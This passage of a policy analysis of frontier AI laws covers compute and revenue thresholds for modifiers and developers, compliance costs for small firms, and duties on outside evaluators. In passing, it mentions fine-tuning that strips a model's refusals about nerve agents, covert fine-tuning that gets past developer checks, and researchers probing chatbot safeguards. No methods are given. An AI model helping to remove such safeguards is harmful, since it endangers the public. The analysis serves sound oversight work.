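The European and Californian limits are equal for firm C only because the base model took exactly 3 × 10^26 operations, one-third of which is 10^26. If the base model had taken 3 × 10^27, firm C would have added only 4% to its compute. The firm would still be a frontier developer in California, but it would have no provider's duties under the European test. If the base model had taken 3 × 10^25, a firm that added 2 × 10^25 would be a provider in Europe but have no duties under SB 53 on either reading. As base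 models grow, firms will be able to make larger modifications without becoming providers under the European test.

The compute tests can also miss the more dangerous firms. Firm C might spend its $167 million teaching the model Finnish and Estonian, while firm B removes the model's refusal to help with nerve agents and firm A connects it to tools that let it attack computer networks. Only firm C would clearly have duties as a developer. The tests in Article 25 and Colorado's law could reach the other two firms, but neither test depends on whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

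### Three ways to deal with modification

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: binding modifiers directly, making the original developer limit modification, and relying on tort law and voluntary guidance. Their "downstream developers" include companies that add scaffolding, so some of their proposals would also cover firms classed here as integrators. They do not analyze companies that use a model as it is.

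If the law bound companies that modify others' models, a regulator could act directly against one that had made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what the law required of them. Even a simple registration duty would help officials learn who was modifying which models.

The main objection is that the law would cover a much larger and more varied group, including many start-ups. Some might abandon their products, and others might ignore the rules because they doubted anyone would check. Regulators would need more staff, and there might not be enough specialists to do the required safety work well. Modifiers may also be unable to comply. A company that fine-tunes a model through an interface may not know how the developer built the safeguards or have enough access to notice that it has damaged them.

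**Making developers limit modification.** A law could require developers to vet customers before letting them fine-tune a model, watch for training data about biological weapons, and cut off customers who break the rules. Developers could also leave a safety margin when testing a model, to allow for likely improvements by others. One suggestion is to block fine-tuning that uses more than a set share of the model's original training compute, such as 10%, unless the developer makes extra checks. In the example, that limit would be 3 × 10^25 operations, which would block firm C but not firm B.

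Many developers already use some of these controls, and the law would still cover only a few companies. But it would give the regulator no direct power over a harmful modifier. A developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbade the parent company to do. Developers might also respond by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. They can't predict every modification, and covert fine-tuning may get past their checks. Many of the controls are impractical for models with public weights, because anyone can download the model and change it without the developer knowing.

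Lawmakers could rely on tort law and guidance to govern companies that modify another developer's model. Tort law lets people sue those who carelessly injure them, so it can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw. It also leaves companies alone until someone is harmed. But a victim would have to show that a modifier was careless and that this caused the injury, and the companies would hold most of the evidence. Tort law also develops slowly, and contracts between developers and modifiers can shift the cost from one to the other.

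Governments can publish guidance without passing a law and use it to try out rules before making them compulsory. A court might also consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But thousands of small modifiers could ignore it, including the few that officials most need to reach.

Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should combine these approaches in stages, starting with guidance. When governments regulate developers, the researchers recommend requiring them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. They also recommend that governments track harm from modified models and be ready to bind some modifiers if the other measures leave too much risk.

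The rule they sketch would apply only to modifiers of models that the law already covers. A modifier would have duties if it had knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes might create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing. They suggest starting with a very high computing threshold, such as 10% of the one that brings a developer's model under the law. With an American threshold of 10^26 operations, that would be 10^25. The modifier would have to register and show either that it hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against it. It might be exempt if the developer had shown that the model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

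This rule would apply to firm B if it had deliberately stripped out the safeguards, but not if it had only taught the model to write insurance letters. That fits the danger better than any of the compute tests does. The rule has drawbacks, which Williams and colleagues partly acknowledge. A modifier would have to judge for itself whether a change might be too risky, and might not be able to measure its own compute use accurately. A company that damaged the safeguards by accident might not realize it had any duties. Someone who planned to build a weapon wouldn't register, although the state could act against that person for not registering before anyone was hurt.

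Lawmakers have so far adopted only parts of this plan. SB 1047 would have made developers consider other companies' modifications and would have bound the largest modifiers. The EU does both to some extent, with a higher threshold for binding companies that modify the biggest models. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks but doesn't explicitly require them to test what happens when a customer fine-tunes the model.

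## What does each choice cost small firms?

Many of the companies that modify or build on other firms' models are small, so a law that bound them would affect businesses very different from OpenAI or Google. CSIS warns that duties on other actors in the chain "could disproportionately affect small businesses integrating AI models into their applications". It gives no cost figures, and none of the American frontier laws and bills it compares puts duties on integrators, so the warning is about a kind of law that no state has passed. The closest evidence comes from rules on data protection and high-risk uses of AI, which do apply to ordinary businesses.

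"Small firm" can describe two kinds of company. The contract-review start-up might have 12 staff and $3 million in revenue. A young AI laboratory might have 150 staff, hardly any sales, and several hundred million dollars a year of investors' money to spend. A cost that would close the start-up would be a tiny share of the laboratory's annual spending.

### Why the same bill weighs more on a small firm

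Suppose, as an illustration, that a law requires a written risk assessment, a part-time compliance officer and outside legal advice, which together cost a firm of any size $200,000 a year.

| | Firm with $5 million in revenue | Firm with $500 million in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance cost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of revenue | 4% | 0.04% |
| Share of profit, at a 10% margin | 40% | 0.4% |

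Larger firms pay more to comply with regulation, but less per employee. California's impact assessment of its consumer privacy rules, which Berkeley Economic Advising and Research prepared for the attorney general in 2019, estimated an initial cost of about $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. By those estimates, a firm with 10 employees would pay $5,000 per employee, while a firm with 2,000 would pay $1,000.

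Those figures are forecasts. They also show how a law that seems to exempt a small firm can still cover it. The privacy act had a revenue test of $25 million, but it also covered a business below that level if the business handled the personal information of 50,000 consumers, households or devices. A website with modest sales and many visitors could easily reach that number.

### What the European Commission expected the AI Act to cost

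The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated compliance costs for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Meeting the requirements would cost the supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, and checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. A business that only used such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

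The last figure is the most relevant to integrators and their customers, and it is fairly low. But the supporting study that the Commission ordered, by Renda and colleagues (2021), also gave a much larger figure of €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. They listed the tasks the law would create, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied those hours by wages.

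Critics seized on this. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who co-wrote the study, replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this treated a worst case as typical. They said many firms already had quality systems and most AI products weren't high-risk.

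Both sides could be right about different firms, because the cost depends heavily on what a firm already does. A company that makes medical devices has a quality system because other laws require one, so the AI Act adds little cost. Software start-ups tend to do the least beforehand. A ten-person start-up selling software that ranks job applicants probably has no quality system and would pay most of the full cost.

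Williams and colleagues point out that companies modifying AI models in Europe must already comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when they train on personal data, and with the Cyber Resilience Act's security standards for digital products. A frontier AI duty would add to these obligations. Some of the paperwork might overlap, but a small firm would still have to pay someone to identify the overlap.

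### What happened to small firms after GDPR

GDPR took effect in May 2018, so economists have been able to measure its effect on firms rather than forecast it. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies that were more and less exposed to European customers, before and after the law, across 61 countries and 34 industries. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by nearly twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

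This is about the strongest support we could expect for CSIS's claim without a study of AI rules themselves. Profits fell four times as much as sales, which also fits the idea that compliance costs, and not only lost customers, caused much of the harm.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied a market full of very small producers, using data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. The exits probably did less harm than their number suggests, because an app isn't a firm and a maker loses little by withdrawing one that nobody uses. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell which of the apps that never appeared would have been good.

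Neither result applies directly to frontier AI. GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data. A duty on integrators could be anything from a one-page registration form to a full risk assessment for every product, and the studies are much more informative about the second than the first. They also leave out most of the public's gains from stronger privacy, which any overall judgement of the law would have to include. The evidence supports CSIS's view of who would suffer most from broad duties. It gives no reason to expect serious damage from a narrow one, such as Williams and colleagues' proposal to bind only those modifiers who knowingly weaken a model's safeguards.

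Rules on the use of AI can hurt developers too. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that higher compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI, so model companies lose customers even when the rules don't cover them. Those losses would hurt a young developer with three large customers sooner than they would hurt Google.

### Revenue tests and spending tests

Legislators can spare small firms in several ways, and the choice matters more to young laboratories than to integrators, because an integrator such as a contract-review start-up is small by any measure.

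SB 53's $500 million test, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, counts only revenue from the preceding calendar year. That figure is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a company knows by January which duties it will have for the year. But the test does not cover laboratories that spend heavily before they sell anything.

Congress started with the same approach. The June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act set its thresholds by revenue alone, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A company that had trained a frontier model counted as a frontier developer only if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $50 million, and as a large one only if it exceeded $500 million.

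The July text of the FRONTIER Act added spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarises its two upper tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI-related development spending over 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must pass both tests to enter a tier. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill's target was "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". The $1 billion spending floor does exclude almost any company that people would normally call a start-up.

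Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the spending test counts money whether a company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so a laboratory can't get below the threshold by changing its accounting. Spending on security and evaluation also counts. A laboratory that had spent $990 million could therefore be classed as large after hiring a security team for $10 million. Leaving these two items out of the total would be easy and would remove a small reason to put off safety work.

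To count as large under the July text, a laboratory must pass the $50 million revenue test as well as the spending test. This leaves a gap, because a laboratory with no revenue would not be large however much it spent. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, welcomes the spending test because it catches laboratories with modest revenue and enormous spending. Its example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI and which the post values at $32 billion.

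Interest alone might put a laboratory over the bill's revenue threshold. An average bank balance of $1 billion at 4% would earn $120 million over three years, well above the threshold. But the bill doesn't define gross revenues, so lawyers could argue about whether interest counts. Dropping the revenue test would be simpler and wouldn't harm small firms, because they don't spend $1 billion on AI.

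### Thresholds that catch more firms over time

A compute threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's original trigger. Legislators responded by also requiring that training cost at least $100 million.

The investor David Sacks made the same complaint in October about a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he attributed to Anthropic. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. If we assume that the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $3.5 million after four years and less than $1 million after eight, which plenty of start-ups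 could afford.

Sacks has a point about laws that use compute alone. His point is much weaker against a law that also sets a high spending threshold, as California's SB 27 would, because cheaper chips don't bring a start-up any closer to spending $1 billion a year on research.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to review its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, taking into account inflation and the falling cost of training. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so small firms would know that an official couldn't bring them under the law later. But if small models became dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to their developers.

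### Exemptions by staff numbers, and Europe's lighter rules

Counting employees is the traditional way to define a small business. Colorado's abandoned 2024 AI Act would have excused some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from writing risk-management policies and impact assessments, provided they didn't train the system on their own data. A firm that had fine-tuned a model on its customers' letters, as many small modifiers do, could have lost the exemption.

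GDPR has a similar weakness. It exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process data, but with exceptions, including one for processing that is more than occasional. Nearly every business runs a payroll and keeps a customer list, so the exemption helps very few of them.

The EU's AI Act mostly reduces small firms' burdens instead of exempting them. The EU counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. As enacted in 2024, the Act lets these firms write simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems and gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide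 turnover, whichever is higher, while a small firm's maximum is the lower of the two. A small firm with €5 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €150,000.

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed extending several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The Omnibus has since become law. Its final text may differ from the proposal in some details, but the EU clearly prefers to lighten the duties of growing companies rather than remove them.

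These concessions make sense for a business that sells recruitment software, but they work badly for AI laboratories, which can do very expensive and possibly dangerous work with few people.

### A laboratory with $60 million in revenue

To see the differences, suppose that a laboratory with 150 staff has trained a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In each of the past three years, it has earned $20 million and spent $400 million on AI development.

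| Law, bill or definition | Size test | Result for the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | More than $500 million in revenue last year | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |
| June federal draft | More than $50 million in revenue last year | Outside the law |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Large frontier developer |
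| SB 27 (California bill) | More than $1 billion in frontier research spending over 12 months | Outside the bill |
| HB 4668 (Michigan bill) | More than $100 million in computing costs over 12 months, and more than $5 million on the model | Large developer, if it did the training in the past year |
| EU AI Act, model rules | No size test; 10^25 operations | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
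| EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 staff, and low turnover or assets | Small or medium-sized, unless a large company owns too much of it |

The last two rows are both correct, because the same laboratory could be one of the most closely regulated model developers in Europe and also a small business by staff and turnover.

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require the laboratory to have a safety framework. It would also require a yearly outside audit. The laboratory would appear in a public federal register that discloses who owns each large developer, according to the forum post on the bill.

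A laboratory newly covered by the FRONTIER Act might have little time to prepare. The Act would apply its coverage tests on the first day of every month. Once the law had been in force for a year, a laboratory that passed $1 billion in spending on 1 March would have until about 30 May to publish its framework and hire an auditor.

Suppose that the framework and audit together cost $3 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The laboratory could afford this, because investors have given it $400 million a year to build frontier models and it can pay for the audit from that money. The $3 million is 15% of the laboratory's revenue but 0.75% of its spending. Spending is the better guide to what an AI laboratory can afford, although revenue is a good guide for a software start-up.

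Penalties are a more serious risk than routine costs for a company like this. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a single 20-day violation could cost the laboratory as much as its annual revenue. Its investors might cover the penalty or stop funding the company.

### Costs that reach small firms through contracts

Even under a developer-only law, the contract-review start-up may take on duties through its contract with the developer. A developer that has 72 hours to report an incident to New York might require its customers to notify it within 24. Its standard terms might also require customers to keep records of the model's output for a year, answer an annual security questionnaire, avoid certain uses, and pay the developer's losses if they break the rules. A start-up with 12 staff has no real chance of negotiating these terms.

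The cost would usually be modest. If the start-up spent 150 hours a year on these tasks at $80 an hour, it would pay $12,000, or 0.4% of its $3 million in revenue. That is far below the $200,000 in the earlier illustration. But a statutory exemption, such as SB 53's $500 million threshold, only protects a start-up from the attorney general, and a developer can still impose strict terms by contract.

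A developer could also decide that small customers aren't worth the trouble. Something similar happened after GDPR, when websites became responsible for much of what their technology suppliers did with visitors' data and initially turned to fewer, larger suppliers. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites and found that they used 15% fewer such suppliers a week after the law took effect. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, so websites may have overreacted at first.

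### Losing access to a model

Williams and colleagues fear that developers will react to their duties by restricting what customers can do. If they do, small firms would suffer first, because vetting a customer costs the developer about the same whether the customer spends $500 or $5 million a year.

Two events in 2026 give some idea of how restricted access works in practice, although neither came from a frontier safety law. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the federal government blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reported that Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1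 July.

A large bank could probably have switched to another supplier for those 19 days, since big companies often have contracts with several, but a start-up whose only product was built on Fable might have had nothing to sell. If Congress gives officials the power to block models, as the bills now before it would, small integrators will need a second model ready, which will add to their testing costs.

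### Answering for a model they can't inspect

Leaving integrators out of a frontier law doesn't protect them from lawsuits. If a start-up's contract-review tool misses a clause and a client loses $2 million, the client will first seek compensation from the start-up. The start-up may be unable to tell whether the error came from its own software or the model, and its contract with the developer may prevent it from recovering the money.

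Developer-only laws help small integrators a little, because they can read SB 53's transparency reports for free. But the risk summaries in those reports deal with catastrophes, so they are of little use to a firm whose tool misreads indemnity clauses. The EU's AI Act goes further by making model providers give documentation to companies that build on their models, as Williams and colleagues note. A small integrator in the EU is therefore legally entitled to information that an American one can only ask for.

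Liability could also move towards the developer. The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a small travel company built an AI agent on another firm's model and the agent broke into an airline's booking system, the airline could then sue the developer, which is far more likely than the travel company to have the money and the technical records. The travel company might still have to show that its own instructions hadn't caused the break-in.

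## Do duties on evaluators drive them away or make them credible?

Many evaluators are as small as the integrators CSIS worries about, and CSIS similarly argues that fewer people may be willing to do evaluations if the law binds evaluators. The opposing argument is that people have little reason to trust an evaluator who is accountable to no one. The closest test of these arguments is what happened to company auditors in the United States after 2002.

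### Why evaluators might leave

CSIS notes that outside evaluators are often independent researchers and that their field is new. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the checking of AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. A law that requires these researchers to write compliance reports, and penalises them if they don't, adds work and legal risk that would lead some to stop evaluating developers and deter others from starting. Developers would have fewer evaluators to choose from, and the public would learn less about dangerous models.

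CSIS offers no data showing that duties drive evaluators away, and writes only that they "may" have a chilling effect. Its two examples are also weaker than it suggests, because neither the Illinois Act nor the Michigan bill lets the state fine an auditor. The argument better fits the July text of the FRONTIER Act, under which an IVO could lose its licence over a weakness that no known test would have found.

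Costs can deter evaluators even without fines. Suppose an evaluator does n audits a year and earns a surplus of m on each. It pays F a year for registration, insurance and record-keeping, however many audits it does. Each audit has a probability p of leading to a sanction that costs the evaluator L. On average, its yearly gain from auditing is

n × (m − p × L) − F

The table uses invented figures, with a surplus of $30,000 per audit. The chance of a sanction on each audit is 0.5% for the careful evaluator and 2% for the careless one.

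| Rules | Careful evaluator, 2 audits a year | Careless evaluator, 20 audits a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed costs of $80,000, sanction of $1 million | Loses $30,000 | Gains $120,000 |
| Fixed costs of $10,000, sanction of $2 million | Gains $30,000 | Loses $210,000 |

High fixed costs drive out small evaluators, including good ones, while sanctions drive out careless evaluators as long as the sanctions depend on carelessness. The FRONTIER Act's revocation clause would raise p for all evaluators.

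A three-person evaluator might still leave the market despite the expected gain, because it couldn't survive a single $2 million sanction. A temporary suspension or a fine linked to the audit fee would be less likely to drive it out.

### Why evaluators might need duties

A strict auditor and a lenient one can both write that a developer has "substantially complied". If customers and officials can't tell the two reports apart, a developer has little reason to hire the strict auditor, who may cost more and cause more trouble.

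Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that designed its safety controls to evaluate them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who can offer them, but the accord does leave those three points undefined.

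The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This overlooks the government's testing agreements with developers, but it fairly describes most other evaluation. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

Even the business groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors to face consequences. Their letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, asked for rules that would make auditors "subject to reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct". They also wanted auditors to be impartial, keep business secrets and follow clear standards. They opposed AB 1405 even though it provided some of this. A coalition that included TechNet, which had signed the letter, also objected to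 the bill's protection for whistleblowers at audit firms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the coalition argued that existing laws protected these employees and that a second set of rules would confuse them.

It is unclear which law on auditors these groups would support. Still, their letter is evidence against the idea that duties on auditors mainly threaten useful evaluation, because the businesses most likely to pay for audits say they don't want auditors without such duties.

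Many evaluators want binding rules too. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). They include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and people who work at METR, Transluce and other evaluation organisations. The signatories want evaluators to be neither owned nor governed by frontier developers, to have no other significant business with those developers, and to accept no payment or reward tied to their findings. They also want conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

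The letter is evidence against a simple version of CSIS's argument, but it doesn't show how many researchers a law would deter. People who sign such letters tend to be committed to the work already. Established evaluators may also benefit from rules that make it harder for newcomers to compete.

The letter cites the Forum's own voluntary standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a developer offering an evaluator a job at four times their current salary halfway through an evaluation.

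AB 1405's ban on job talks during a covered audit is stricter than AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Neither deals well with a subtler pressure that Bak-Coleman describes, the evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model if its report is harsh.

### What happened to small company auditors

In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a US public company must register with the PCAOB, follow its standards and accept its inspections. Until then the profession had mostly supervised itself, with accounting firms reviewing one another.

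*Small Accounting Firms Exit Auditing*, a press report from the time, describes a partner at Aronson & Co., a Maryland firm, who spent more than 100 hours preparing the registration form. Reznick Fedder & Silverman, a larger firm with about 600 employees, audited only about nine public companies. If its form also took 100 hours, that would be about 11 hours per public client, compared with 100 hours for a firm with only one.

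Many small auditors left the market for Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) audits. *Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* (Read, Rama and Raghunandan, 2004) used companies' SEC disclosures to find that 47 local and regional firms gave up all their SEC audits in 2002 and 2003, compared with 8 in the previous two years. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counted over 600 departures among auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients. This count is probably so much higher because it didn't depend on firms announcing that they were leaving.

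DeFond and Lennox then compared the small auditors that left with those that stayed. The leavers were more likely to have avoided reviews by other accountants or broken the PCAOB's rules, and reviewers and inspectors had criticised them more severely. When the leavers' clients moved to new auditors, those auditors were more likely to issue a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox read this as a sign of better auditing and concluded that the inspections had improved audit quality.

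Some of these measures are open to doubt. A firm that had already decided to leave had little reason to follow the PCAOB's rules, so its violations may reflect that decision more than its competence. A new auditor who was nervous after Enron might have warned investors about healthy companies, so more warnings don't always mean better audits. The severity of the criticism in earlier reviews is stronger evidence.

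Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, tested the result with accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to flatter profits, and with restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. On these other measures, they did not find that the leavers had done worse work.

The disagreement matters for AI because the two studies measured different things. Criticism from a reviewer is like finding that an evaluator's methods are sloppy, while a restatement is closer to discovering that a model the evaluator approved was dangerous. The public cares more about dangerous models being approved, but the evidence that weaker auditors left is poor when restatements are the measure of quality.

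The departures don't seem to have caused a general shortage. GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that smaller public companies had been able to get the audits they needed, and that many had moved from the largest accounting firms to mid-sized and small ones.

Read and colleagues found that many local and regional firms with no SEC clients in 2002 had registered with the PCAOB even though they didn't have to. In interviews, partners said they mainly wanted to show private clients that their audits were good. These firms accepted the paperwork that made others leave because registration gave them a credential.

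The inspections probably also improved the work of the firms that stayed. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share* summarises the research as suggesting that the inspections raised audit quality overall.

Regulation is no longer the main reason firms give for leaving the register. MY-CPE's *Why PCAOB Registered Firms Are Sitting Out Public Audits*, from a company that trains accountants, reports that the number of registered firms fell from 1,544 to 1,444 during 2025. Of the firms that withdrew, 7% blamed increased regulation, while 58% did no work that required registration. The 7% is probably too low, because a firm that gave up its public clients years ago to avoid the rules would now be counted in the 58%.

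### How far the comparison goes

New duties under Sarbanes-Oxley did drive out many small auditors, which supports CSIS's claim that duties would drive evaluators away. The law's history gives much less support to CSIS's claim that the public would lose useful work as a result.

But the United States could manage without 600 small auditors because it had many others with similar training who could usually replace them. Frontier AI has few evaluators, and their skills differ. If a law drove away one of the few teams that can test whether a model helps people grow dangerous viruses, an accounting firm couldn't take over the work. Desai, who has a stake in the assurance business, accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different expertise, and that neither kind automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Strict rules could therefore leave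 plenty of auditors to check whether a developer followed its framework but hardly anyone to test its models.

Public companies had to buy audits both before and after 2002, so the Act mainly raised auditors' costs. A new AI law might require audits and regulate auditors at the same time, which would bring evaluators customers as well as costs. In an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed much of the growth of AI audit firms such as Holistic AI and Babl to New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of automated hiring tools.

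More auditors don't guarantee better audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors it considers necessary for outside assessment to work. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the New York law as a warning, because the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center fears that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

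### Legal risks that evaluators already face

CSIS's argument concerns new duties, but evaluators can get into legal trouble even without them. For example, a university researcher might open an ordinary chatbot account and try to get past the safeguards to see whether the chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. The terms of service may forbid this, and the developer could close the account or sue for breach of contract.

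NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, also lists copyright claims and claims for getting around the controls that hide parts of a system. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans accessing a computer without authorisation, is a further risk, because a developer might argue that a researcher who opened a second account after a ban had broken it. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, so the developer might well lose, but defending the case could still cost more than the researcher's yearly budget.

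Evaluators who work with a developer's permission face fewer of these risks, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements. If an agreement covers everything the evaluator learns, the developer can threaten to sue even over an embarrassing report that contains no trade secrets.

People who look for security flaws in ordinary software have protections with no equivalent in AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes companies' voluntary promises not to take action against them, established customs for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the Department of Justice. In 2022 the department told federal prosecutors not to charge security researchers who act in good faith. In March 2024 over 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for comparable protection for AI safety research.

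Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where speakers called for both legal and technical protection for researchers. Legal protection would take the form of a safe harbour, a guarantee that a researcher who follows certain rules won't face legal action. Technical protection would mean that a developer couldn't simply close the researcher's chatbot account.

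A safe harbour needs a workable test of good faith, because someone trying to make a nerve agent could also claim to be doing research. A law could protect only researchers who register their plans beforehand, keep dangerous results private and give the developer time to fix any problems they find. These conditions would be duties, but researchers might welcome them in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

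A statute would protect researchers more reliably than a developer's voluntary safe harbour, which the developer could withdraw, perhaps just after a researcher has found something serious. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover outside researchers.

### Rules that good evaluators could live with

The simplest way to deter fewer evaluators is to bind only those paid to do an audit that the law requires, as the 2025 version of AB 1405 did. The bill would have put no duties on university researchers who weren't doing such audits. A firm whose report a developer used to meet a state requirement would have had to publish its procedures, follow accepted best practices and keep its records for ten years. Legislators could add an explicit exemption for research to make clear that a laboratory doesn't become an auditor by accepting a developer's grant.

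The standard of fault matters as much as the number of duties. The 2025 version of AB 1405 banned auditors from "knowingly" making a material misrepresentation. That ban would hardly worry honest auditors, but it would also excuse those who were careless. The FRONTIER Act's revocation clause is at the other extreme. A reasonable-care standard would fit the evidence better than either.

Evaluators also need to be able to publish what they find. In June 2026 Anthropic released a proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, which the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes at length. Under the proposal, developers would have to hire a qualified evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review of the report. It couldn't copy, keep or disclose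 confidential information, but it could otherwise publish nearly anything, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. The proposal also recommends standards for evaluators, a possible licensing system, and public or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

This is a sensible trade, and a generous one from a company that would itself be evaluated. The main difficulty is that "confidential" would cover details such as a model's architecture, size and cost. An evaluator might need some of those details to explain a finding, and the passages the committee quotes don't specify who would decide a dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests a partial answer, which is to let developers request redactions only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and customers' privacy.

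The letter also asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and to fund them so that they are confident the money will continue after an unflattering report. Without legal protection, the freedom to publish would be little use to a small evaluator that couldn't afford a court case.

Whistleblower protection needs careful wording too. The 2025 version of AB 1405 protected an audit firm's employees if they reported that the firm itself had broken the rules. It didn't mention employees who learned that the developer was hiding a dangerous test result. It also let auditors disclose a client's confidential information in response to an official inquiry, but not on their own initiative. An auditor who found the hidden result might therefore have had to wait for a state official to ask about it. A clause allowing auditors to report serious dangers to the attorney general in confidence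 would fix this and place almost no burden on honest evaluators.

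## How does a law's scope shape the market for outside evaluation?

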